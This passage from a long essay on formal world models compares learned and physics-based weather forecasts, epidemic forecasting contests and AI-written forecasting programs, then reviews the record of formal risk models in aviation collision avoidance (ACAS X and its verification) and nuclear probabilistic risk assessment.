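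The best-known version of the general argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which is about how to build AI systems. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, observed that researchers kept putting their own knowledge of a field into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress levelled off, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and much the same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that encoded facts about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that the outside world is endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods for finding and capturing that complexity.

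Dalrymple quoted this conclusion in the programme's founding thesis and claimed to follow it. In ARIA's plan, the language specifies how models are built, and AI systems supply their content under expert supervision. ARIA's revised thesis applies the same reasoning to notation, arguing that committing to any single existing modelling language would limit what the toolkit could cover.

This is a good reply to the charge that people would be describing the world by hand, but part of the objection remains because ARIA still wants models that experts can audit. If the most accurate description of a storm has no readable form, requiring one reduces accuracy, however capable the AI system that writes the model. Sutton's chess example is weaker evidence against ARIA's approach than it seems, because the 1997 program was given the exact rules of chess, and search replaced only human strategy. But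 MuZero later mastered chess without being given the rules. Researchers have to measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring readable models in each field, and weather forecasters have by far the best measurements.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

A numerical weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. It divides the air into boxes, solves the equations for how air moves and exchanges heat, steps forward a few minutes and repeats. It uses approximate rules for clouds and other processes smaller than a box. Because small errors in the starting state grow quickly, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If 10 runs out of 50 put London above 35 degrees, the forecast probability is 20 per cent. The usual standard of comparison is the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range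 Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

GenCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, contains none of those equations. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained it on 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a physical model to old observations. The network receives two states of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and a field of random noise. It refines the noise in stages until it resembles a plausible change over the next 12 hours, then adds that change to the latest state. The result becomes an input for the next round, and 30 rounds make a 15-day forecast. In symbols, with Xᵗ for the weather at step t, the network learns one conditional distribution and multiplies it along the forecast:

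P(X¹, …, X³⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = ∏ P(Xᵗ⁺¹ | Xᵗ, Xᵗ⁻¹), for t from 0 to 29

Running the model repeatedly with different noise produces an ensemble of different forecasts. One 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on a single specialised chip.

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with the European ensemble on the weather of 2019, using the continuous ranked probability score. This score compares the whole forecast distribution with what happened, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. GenCast was significantly better on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 targets, each a combination of variable, height and lead time.

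They also calculated the forecasts' value to people who have to act on them. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of the damage the heatwave would do to an unprepared town, the town should prepare whenever the probability of a heatwave exceeds 5 per cent. Knowing why GenCast predicts heat would not help the town make this decision. By this measure, GenCast's forecasts of very rare heat one day ahead were 1.9 times as valuable as the European ensemble's.

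Learned models have since gone into daily use. ECMWF has run its own learned ensemble alongside its physical one since 1 July 2025. At launch, the learned ensemble was up to 20 per cent better on many measures, including surface temperature, despite using a 31-kilometre grid rather than the physical ensemble's 9-kilometre one. A later ECMWF scorecard shows gains of up to 25 per cent, but worse forecasts of conditions high in the atmosphere. Version two, which ECMWF announced in May 2026, added waves and snow cover, and its single-forecast version beats the physical model on both. The physical model has also improved, with errors in its ensemble's surface temperatures and winds falling by 10 per cent, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026).

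Learned models' lead is at least as clear for hurricanes. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September Google DeepMind's model had the year's most accurate forecasts of hurricane tracks in the Atlantic and in the eastern and central Pacific. It also beat the official forecasts of America's National Hurricane Center for the second season running. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how in October the model placed Hurricane Isaias's landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana. The track errors over two seasons are good evidence of the model's lead, and Isaias is a single example of it.

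Sutton's argument has held up well for ordinary weather, but the learned models still depend on the physical ones. ECMWF trains its learned ensemble on ERA5 and then on its own operational analyses, which are estimates of the current weather that its physical system produces by combining a short forecast with new observations. Each new forecast also starts from such an analysis, so a weather service that switched off its physical model would lose the starting point for its learned one. Researchers have begun to build networks that forecast directly from observations, which would loosen this dependence.

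### Record-breaking weather

Critics of learned models expected them to fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data, because a network learns only from past examples, whereas a numerical model's equations still apply beyond the old record. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They collected every case that broke one of these records in 2018 and 2020. 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many of these came from the same event in neighbouring cells.

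The contest compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution numerical forecast, with the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all weather, most of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short the wider the margin by which a record was broken, as if each location had a soft limit. In the press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

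Three replies that appeared in October 2026 considerably change the interpretation of the test. All three start from the fact that the learned models tested were deterministic, meaning they issue one number instead of a range. Engineers typically train such a network to minimise squared error, so it learns to forecast the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees with equal probability, and the local record is 41. A network that forecasts the average will predict 39. Whenever the record is broken, the temperature is 42, so the forecast is 3 degrees too low even though the network has the odds exactly right. Selecting more extreme outcomes makes the shortfall larger. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken do not show that a network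 cannot extrapolate.

This does not fully explain why HRES did better. A single physical run drawn at random from the same four outcomes would also average 39, so on record days it would fall short by the same 3 degrees on average, and its typical error would be larger. HRES must have had some other advantage, and the choice of reference data is a likely one. Nobody has a perfect record of the weather in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. The operational analysis comes from the same system as HRES and probably shares some of its local biases. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on the observed records with either reference,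 so that part of the original finding seems more robust.

The result also depends on how errors are counted. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison for 2022 with several error measures in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* HRES did best when they counted only records that occurred, because this ignores false alarms. It did worst in forecasts further ahead on a measure that penalises false alarms more heavily than misses. Their counts for heat, scaled here to 100 actual records and rounded, show why.

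| Model | Kind | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | Numerical | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | Learned | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | Learned | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | Learned | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Which of these forecasts is best depends on who is using it. Suppose a warning costs a city £1m and prevents all the damage if the heat arrives. For every 100 records, HRES gives 114 more warnings than Aurora, including 26 more that are useful. The city should therefore prefer HRES if a record that arrives without warning does more than about £4.4m of damage, and Aurora if it does less. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contain roughly the same information about extremes and differ mainly in how readily they predict one.

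The newer learned models give probabilities, so each city can set its own threshold. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares GenCast and its successor WeatherNext 2 with the European ensemble over land in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every member of the European ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2. In London during the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature exceeded every member of the European ensemble even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

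Wessel and colleagues also ran into the reference problem. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead and sometimes fell behind. The group therefore scored the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which neither network had trained on directly. On a score for the forecast probability of a record, WeatherNext 2 was 10 per cent better than the European ensemble at three days ahead and 19 per cent better at three and a half days, when most of the world's land is in daylight. This is the most convincing result in the dispute, although it covers a single year.

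Van Velthoven and colleagues also tested forecasts of heat well beyond the old record. Two days ahead, four learned ensembles beat the European one by 18 to 34 per cent at the record itself, and by 55 to 62 per cent at two standard deviations above it. The second range overstates their advantage. Only 28 cases got that hot, and the European ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often, so the learned models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 was 18 per cent worse than the European ensemble. For cold records, the learned models also did better on the extremes that happened. Results for wind were mixed.

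Forecasting extreme heat and cold, then, no longer requires physical models as a general rule. But breaking a local record is a fairly mild test of extrapolation. London first reached forty degrees in 2022, but that temperature is unremarkable in Seville, so a network trained on global data has many examples of such days. Someone sizing a reservoir for the 2080s needs to know about a climate that no part of the training data covers, and none of these contests tests predictions of such a climate.

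### Physics with a network inside

Modellers can combine both methods in one system. The engineer with the town's water tank could keep the stated rule for the water level and train a network only to predict how much water people draw, based on the weather and the day of the week. The model would still conserve water, and the engineer could still model a stronger pump by changing one number. A network trained to predict the whole system from years of data with the old pump would have no examples of the new one.

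NeuralGCM, a model from Google, divides the atmosphere in a similar way. A conventional solver handles large-scale air movement, and a neural network estimates the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes in each column. The developers train the two together, so the network learns corrections that work well inside the solver. In 2023 Price and colleagues called NeuralGCM's ensemble forecasts competitive with operational ones, but noted that its grid was far coarser and that the model would be hard to scale up. NeuralGCM has not surpassed purely learned models at daily forecasting.

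Its physical core also gives limited protection against new conditions. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate* that their model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The network inside it learned how clouds behave in the present climate, and even a correct solver around that network provides no information about how clouds will behave in a warmer one.

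A much simpler hybrid did surprisingly well in the heat contest. Weather services routinely correct a numerical ensemble with a statistical formula. The one Wessel and colleagues used takes the ensemble's average m and variance s² and replaces them with

μ = a + b·m + a seasonal term, and σ² = γ + δ·s²

They fitted the coefficients for each place from two years of past forecasts. This cut the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member predicted from 39–45 per cent to 9–16 per cent, about the same as for the learned models. Much of the physical model's trouble with records therefore came from local bias and overconfidence, which a few fitted coefficients can correct. The corrected model's probability forecasts for records still scored worse than those of the learned ensembles, partly because the correction made it predict too many records.

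The correction is transparent and does not change the physics. For a planner who needs a forecast's causes stated, a readable model with a fitted correction may be better than a neural network alone or an uncorrected model. But the planner has to refit the correction when conditions change, which is possible only for forecasts short-range enough to check against outcomes.

### Epidemics, where data are scarce

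Weather is close to an ideal subject for a learned model. Forty years of ERA5 contain about 29,000 half-day steps, each covering the entire globe, and the physical laws governing the weather did not change in that time. Epidemic models have much less data to learn from, since the same period contains only about forty influenza winters, and forecasters had no earlier COVID-19 data in early 2020.

American researchers have run public epidemic forecasting contests, known as forecasting hubs, in which many teams submit predictions in a common format for others to score. *A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting in the United States* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over seven flu seasons. Some were mechanistic, tracking how people pass from healthy to infected to recovered, and others were statistical, extending patterns from past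 seasons. The best models of each kind scored about the same. The statistical models did slightly better at forecasting one week ahead, as one would expect, since next week's flu levels mostly resemble this week's.

More than 90 research groups took part in the hub for COVID-19. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated its forecasts of deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. Of the 27 models that took part consistently, a third failed to beat a naive baseline. The most consistently accurate forecast combined all the teams' predictions. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

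Combining forecasts helps when the models make different mistakes. If a mechanistic model predicts 120 deaths, a statistical one predicts 90 and the true number is 100, their average of 105 is off by only 5. Two statistical models trained on the same data will often err in the same direction, so averaging them gains little. A mechanistic world model can therefore be of modest use in a combination even if it isn't the most accurate member, because its errors come from wrong assumptions about the disease rather than from quirks of last year's data.

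### Forecasting programs written by AI

AI systems can now write forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025) describes one built at Google. A language model writes a program for a task that has a numerical score. The system runs the program, records the score, and uses a tree search to choose which of the programs so far to revise next. It can also draw on published research and combine ideas from existing methods. On COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, it produced 14 models that outperformed the hub's combined forecast, which had beaten every individual team.

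The comparison was retrospective, so the programs did not face the late data corrections and surprises that live forecasters do. A search that tries many programs also tends to favour some that scored well by luck, so the top scores tend to overstate accuracy. Still, 14 separate programs beat a combined forecast, which is hard to do.

The system uses the general methods that Sutton recommends in the bitter lesson, search and learning, but it finds a program that a person can read. This is the best evidence so far for ARIA's reply, at least in a field with little data, where giant networks have less to train on. Calling the programs world models would be going too far, however, because the search selects only for a good score. If a program that tracks infections and one that extends last month's curve score equally well, the search does not favor the one that states causes.

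Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a stricter version. A language model would write a small world model in a formal language such as PRISM, a model checker would test it against a specification, and the language model would use any counterexample to revise it. An agent would then act on the model, gather new observations and repeat the process. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, without experiments, and expects that generated programs may be inconsistent. The components already exist, though. An epidemiologist could add a requirement to the score, such as that the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people always add up to the population, and the search would then have to discard every program that violates it.

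### Forecasts and interventions

Almost none of the mechanistic models in these contests are formal. ECMWF's physical model is a very large conventional program, and most of the epidemic models are ordinary code. Translating one of them into a language with exact semantics, while keeping every equation and number the same, would not change its forecasts or scores. The contests therefore test whether stated causes improve predictions, but not whether it is worth making a model checkable or easy to combine with others. A defeat for the European ensemble is not evidence against doing so.

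These contests also leave out the question planners ask most often, which is what would happen if they did something different. GenCast's formula predicts the next state from the last two and doesn't take an action as an input, because forecasters don't control the weather. A world model in the sense of guaranteed-safe AI does take one. A network can be excellent at forecasting the next state and still be useless for predicting the effects of an action.

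Suppose that infections are rising in 100 regions and falling in another 100, and that a lockdown cuts deaths by a third in both groups.

| Infections | Regions that lock down | Deaths in each | Regions that don't | Deaths in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 80 | 200 | 20 | 300 |
| Falling | 10 | 20 | 90 | 30 |

On average, the regions that locked down had 180 deaths and the others had 79. A model given only whether a region had locked down would forecast best by predicting those averages. A minister who read the forecasts as advice would conclude that lockdowns more than double deaths. A learned model that was also given whether infections were rising would get the effect right. The problem arises whenever the data omit something that influenced the decision, whether or not the model is a neural network, and forecast scores do not reveal the omission as long as governments keep deciding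 in the same way.

A mechanistic model avoids this problem because the modeller specifies that lockdowns reduce contacts and that contacts spread the disease. This fixes the direction of the effect but not its size, and in CovidSim the effect of distancing was among the most influential inputs and the hardest to predict. Good forecasts help somewhat, since a model that cannot reproduce recent deaths deserves little trust when it predicts the effect of a lockdown.

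Wang and colleagues also point out that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that decisions based on a learned model are safe, because a search for the best action can pick one whose value the model overestimates. The same can happen with a readable model, but an engineer can at least look up which assumption made the chosen action seem so good.

Some epidemiologists have tried to score "what if" projections directly. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked teams to project cases and deaths months ahead under stated conditions, such as high or low vaccine uptake. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*, found that the scenarios stayed realistic for 22 weeks on average before a new variant invalidated their assumptions. While the assumptions held, the teams'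 combined projection was more reliable than any single model's. But the researchers could check projections only for conditions that roughly came about. If vaccine uptake was high, they could not check the projections for low uptake, or the projected difference between the two, which a health minister would need to know when deciding how much to spend on vaccination.

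## The record of formal risk models in aviation and nuclear power

Planners need advice on what to do, while forecasting contests score only predictions. Aviation and nuclear power, the industries whose safety ARIA wanted its gatekeeper to match, have built models to give such advice. The designers of one cockpit alarm used a probabilistic model of aircraft encounters to decide what the alarm should tell the pilot. Nuclear operators use logical diagrams of equipment failure to decide which parts matter most and when to repair them. Both kinds of model count as formal because software can query them exactly. People used both without first proving that any controller was safe.

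### How ACAS X gets its advice

Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the direction that gives more separation. Real pilots' responses vary more than this. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller whose instruction contradicted it. TCAS did not reverse its advice to the pilot who was following it.

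ACAS X is the planned successor. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain how a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory replaced the rules with a table that a computer calculates from a model:

1. The team divides encounters into as many as 10 million states. A state records facts such as the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed and the time left before a possible collision.
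2. For each state and each piece of advice, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities allow for pilots who respond late or not at all.
3. The team puts a price on outcomes. A near-collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing earlier advice costs something too.
4. A computer finds the cheapest advice for every state, working backwards from the moment of possible collision.
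5. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second and looks up the advice.

Invented numbers can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose that an aircraft is one block of altitude above another, with one time step left before they pass. Without advice, it has a 10 per cent chance of drifting down into the other's block. If the pilot hears "climb", the chance is 1 per cent. The penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 20 for an alert.

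No alert: 0.10 × 1,000 = 100

Climb: 20 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 30

The table entry is therefore "climb", and 30 becomes the penalty for being in that state. One step earlier, the computer uses this 30 as it used the 1,000, and so on back through the whole table. If the penalty for an alert were 100 points instead of 20, the total for "climb" would be 110 and the entry would be "no alert". The penalties are a matter of judgement, and the team adjusted the system over six rounds of simulation after experts reviewed the results.

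The full calculation covers more possible paths than there are particles in the universe, but working backwards takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer. The calculation also produced advice that surprised engineers who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height and still have some time, it can be best to wait before alerting the pilot, because it may soon become clear which aircraft will end up higher, and an early alert might send the pilot the wrong way.

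### Fewer alarms and fewer simulated collisions

Kochenderfer and colleagues tested the table on more than 100,000 real encounters that had set off TCAS alerts, and on simulated ones drawn from a statistical model of American airspace. Compared with TCAS, ACAS X cut the risk of a near-collision by 47 per cent and the number of alerts by 40 per cent. Out of every 1,000 near-collisions that would occur with no system, about 90 remained with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X.

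The exception was aircraft approaching parallel runways, where ACAS X gave 38 per cent more alerts than TCAS. The model used for the optimisation did not include these approaches. An optimised table can be worse than hand-written rules in situations that its model leaves out.

A later European test found a smaller gain when pilots followed the advice. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with the current TCAS on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. ACAS Xa's safety benefit was 16 to 24 per cent greater than that of TCAS when pilots followed the advice and about 47 per cent greater when one pilot ignored it. The larger gain in the second case is consistent with a model that allows for pilots who ignore advice. Pilots also received about 60 per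 cent fewer instructions to manoeuvre with ACAS Xa. TCAS did slightly better between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system.

These are good results, but the tests were not fully independent of the design. EUROCONTROL adapted its encounter model from one made at Lincoln Laboratory, so the two models may share errors about how aircraft move. But EUROCONTROL refitted its model to more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, which should have removed some of those errors.

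No airline uses ACAS Xa yet. The European Union has allowed it as an alternative to TCAS since 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union (2025). In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026), a manufacturer's product manager expects it to arrive between 2035 and 2040, because American rules require it only on entirely new types of aircraft. Of the two systems, only TCAS has a record in airline service. According to a US Federal Aviation Administration presentation cited by The Air Current, the risk of a mid-air collision has fallen by 90 per cent since Congress required TCAS, partly because of the system.

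Even a perfect table helps only where designers let the system use it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington at a height where TCAS gives no instructions to manoeuvre, and 67 people died. After investigating, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wants the FAA to require ACAS X on new and existing airliners. In its letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) also asks for a study of whether ACAS Xa could safely give alerts closer to the ground.

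### What the proof found

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the table against a separate model that described the aircraft's motion with differential equations. For each piece of advice, they worked out the positions from which a pilot who follows it cannot have a near-collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They then proved the formulas for these safe regions correct in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix smooth motion with sudden switches.

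Suppose that two aircraft fly level at the same height, 8,500 feet apart, and approach each other at 800 feet a second. They will be within 500 feet horizontally in 10 seconds. One pilot hears an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, which is 25 feet a second, and pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft gains at least

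25 × 10 − 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 211 feet

in that time, which is enough. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, the aircraft gains only about 86 feet, so the advice came too late to guarantee safety.

Jeannin and colleagues ran this kind of check on all 648 billion combinations of conditions stored in a development version of the table, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. They first checked whether each initial piece of advice would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. The advice failed in about 15 billion of 196 billion cases, though different advice would have passed. Many of these failures are harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later.

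Allowing for one later correction reduced the number of failures to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and how hard the pilot was assumed to react. That is at most 0.14 per cent of the table. Some of these cases may also be harmless, since the formulas are conservative.

In one of the failures from the first test, an aircraft climbs at 33 feet a second towards another that is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet a second, and they will pass in 20 seconds. If the pilot keeps climbing at that rate, the aircraft will pass about 560 feet above the other. The table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after gaining about 70 feet, while the other aircraft descends 500, which leaves roughly 30 feet between them. Unless ACAS X changed its advice in time, the advice would cause a near-collision. The ACAS X team had already found this flaw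 by simulation and was working on a fix.

The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at a constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that such restrictions weaken the guarantee in real airspace. The check also assumes perfect sensors and covers only the conditions stored in the table, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the check a thorough test of the table and not a verification.

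Most of the measured gain therefore came from the model. Kochenderfer's team had reported far fewer simulated near-collisions and alerts years before Jeannin's group published its results. The proof gave the designers difficult cases for further testing and formulas they can apply to any later version of the table. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this reduced the risk of collision. Engineers could have gained some of these benefits without a proof, by scanning the table with an unproved formula. The proof assured them that the formula was right, which is useful when the algebra involves 18 variables.

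The human work needed for that assurance is decreasing. The original proof took hundreds of hours, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that automatically derives an explicit formula for the safe region.

### Event trees and fault trees

Nuclear engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment, which includes event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree shows how one of those systems could fail. It joins the failures of parts with "and" where all of them must fail to bring the system down, and with "or" where any one is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues note that calculating with a fault tree amounts to deduction in probabilistic logic.

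Here is a reactor with invented numbers. It loses outside power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Two diesel generators stand by, and each fails to start with probability 0.02. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core. The pump fails if its turbine will not start (0.03), a valve sticks (0.01) or the battery for its controls is flat (0.01), which makes about 0.05 in total. If the failures are independent, power cuts damage the core at a rate of

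0.05 × 0.02² × 0.05 = 0.000001 a year

or once in a million years. Suppose that small leaks of cooling water add another 2 in a million. The total, 3 in a million, is the reactor's core-damage frequency.

An engineer can now measure how much each part matters. One measure is the share of the total risk that involves the part's failure, which is a third for a diesel generator and about 7 per cent for the pump's valve. Another is how much the risk would rise if the part were certain to fail. It would rise 17-fold for one generator and 7-fold for the valve. American industry guidance commonly treats a part as important if its share exceeds 0.5 per cent or its certain failure would more than double the risk. Since 2004 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, has let operators relax some special requirements for parts that matter little.

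The same model helps to schedule repairs. While one generator is out of service, the rate of core damage from power cuts is 50 in a million a year. While the steam pump is out, the rate is 20 in a million. If both are out, only one generator remains and the rate is 1,000 in a million. Repairing both in the same week therefore carries about 14 times as much risk as repairing them in separate weeks. Since 2000 the NRC has required operators to assess and manage the risk before they start maintenance, and many use software that updates the calculation as equipment goes in and out of service.

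This has probably saved money as well as reduced risk, because operators can do more repairs while the reactor is running. American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of their maximum output around 1980 and have produced about 90 per cent since the early 2000s. Better management, longer fuel cycles and the closure of poorly performing plants also contributed, so the models explain at most part of the improvement.

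A risk model can also expose one bad design choice. NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, put the core-damage frequency at Zion, in Illinois, at about 1 in 3,000 a year. Much of that risk came from a single cooling-water system. If it failed, the seals on the main pumps could leak, and the pumps meant to replace the lost water would fail too. The operator agreed to changes that cut the estimate to about 1 in 16,000. The finding was valuable even if both figures were several times too high or too low, because the weakness was real and the operator could fix it.

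### How many cores have melted

The first large assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, commissioned it in 1972, and the NRC published it in 1975. The study estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate there should have been about one core melt.

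Five reactor cores melted in the best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. But analysts disagree over what to count. For each count, the last column of the table gives the chance of seeing at least that many if the 1975 estimate were right for every reactor and the items counted were independent.

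| What is counted | Number | Observed rate | Chance if the 1975 estimate were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted reactor in the three accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Each accident, with Fukushima counted once | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 26% |
| Each melted reactor, plus four early partial melts | 9 | 1 in 2,200 | About 1 in a million |

The four early accidents were at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and Saint-Laurent in France, which had two. Each damaged a small part of the core in a reactor of a design that hardly anyone uses today. Defenders of the estimates leave out Chernobyl because its Soviet design was unlike any that Rasmussen's team studied. Critics answer that people choose these exclusions only after an accident has shown what was wrong with the reactor.

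Counting all three Fukushima reactors gives the right average rate per reactor, but it exaggerates the evidence against the model because one tsunami caused all three melts. If Fukushima is counted as one accident, there have been three accidents in total, about three times the predicted rate, and chance could explain the difference. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the 1975 figure was too low. It is stronger evidence against later assessments that put the risk for typical reactors at 1 in 50,000 or lower. At 1 in 50,000, the chance of three or more separate accidents by now would be under 1 per cent.

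The industry replies that the plants have changed. After Three Mile Island, American operators improved their training and control rooms. After Fukushima, many plants bought portable pumps and generators and stored them out of reach of floods. These changes should help, but the record since then is too short to show by how much. Reactors have run for roughly 6,000 reactor-years since 2011 without a core melt. The chance of such a run is 41 per cent if accidents still happen at the old rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years, and 74 per cent if the rate has fallen to one per 20,000. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents was used.

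Designers of the newest reactors quote core-damage frequencies below 1 in a million per reactor-year, which nobody can check by counting accidents. Supporting such a figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 million reactor-years without an accident, or 7,500 years for 400 reactors.

### Do the models rank risks better?

Nuclear engineers often say that the models are more reliable for ranking risks than for estimating them. In 1978 a review for the NRC, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, concluded that the *Reactor Safety Study* had greatly understated its uncertainty, and that nobody could tell whether its absolute figures were too high or too low. But the review supported the method and recommended that regulators use it more.

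The accident at Three Mile Island came a few months later and supported that view. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, equipment faults and human error contributed more to the risk. At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation turned down the emergency supply. The 1990 study similarly found that a complete loss of electricity was the largest internal risk at both of the boiling-water plants it examined, and loss of electricity later destroyed the boiling-water reactors at Fukushima.

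This success is partly due to the fact that an error that multiplies the risk of every option by the same amount doesn't change their order. If the invented reactor loses outside power three times as often as the engineer thinks, the risk during each planned repair triples, but doing both in the same week is still about 14 times worse. The same applies to the comparisons between ACAS X and TCAS. If the simulated airspace contains twice as many dangerous encounters as the real one, both systems have twice as many near-collisions in the simulation, and the percentage difference between them stays the same.

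Errors that affect only some of the options can change how they rank. In the invented reactor, leaks are twice as dangerous as power cuts. If a shared fault has a 0.002 probability of disabling both generators, the risk from power cuts rises from 1 to 6 in a million and overtakes the risk from leaks. An engineer who relied on the first ranking would spend the repair budget on the wrong system.

Fukushima was a worse case of the same problem. The earthquake cut the outside power, and the tsunami then flooded generators, switchgear and batteries. The plant's risk assessments had concentrated on failures inside the plant and did not include a tsunami. If a flood that disables every safety system strikes the invented reactor once in 1,000 years, it raises the core-damage frequency from 3 in a million to about 1,000 in a million. Flood defences would then deserve more attention than every item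 on the original list, but ranking the items on that list could not have shown this, because the list did not include floods.

The claim about rankings therefore holds for similar options that the model covers equally well, such as two repair schedules or two versions of an alarm. It is much weaker for comparing a familiar equipment fault with a rare flood, because the two estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. Regulators also cannot avoid absolute figures entirely. The NRC treats a change to a plant as very small if it adds less than 1 in a million a year to the core-damage frequency. If the model understates all risks fivefold, a change that appears to add 0.9 in a million a year actually adds 4.5 in a million.

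### What newer models can borrow

A team that builds a formal model of a vaccine supply chain could reasonably use it first to compare schedules or find a single supplier on whom the whole chain depends. It should be much more cautious about claiming that the chain will fail once in 10,000 years. The team can also test parts of the model without waiting for a disaster. Nuclear operators regularly start their standby generators and record the failures, and the NRC has analysed near-misses since the years after Three Mile Island to estimate how close each came to damaging a core. Records like these can show that a failure rate in the model is wrong, and sometimes that two failures have a common cause.

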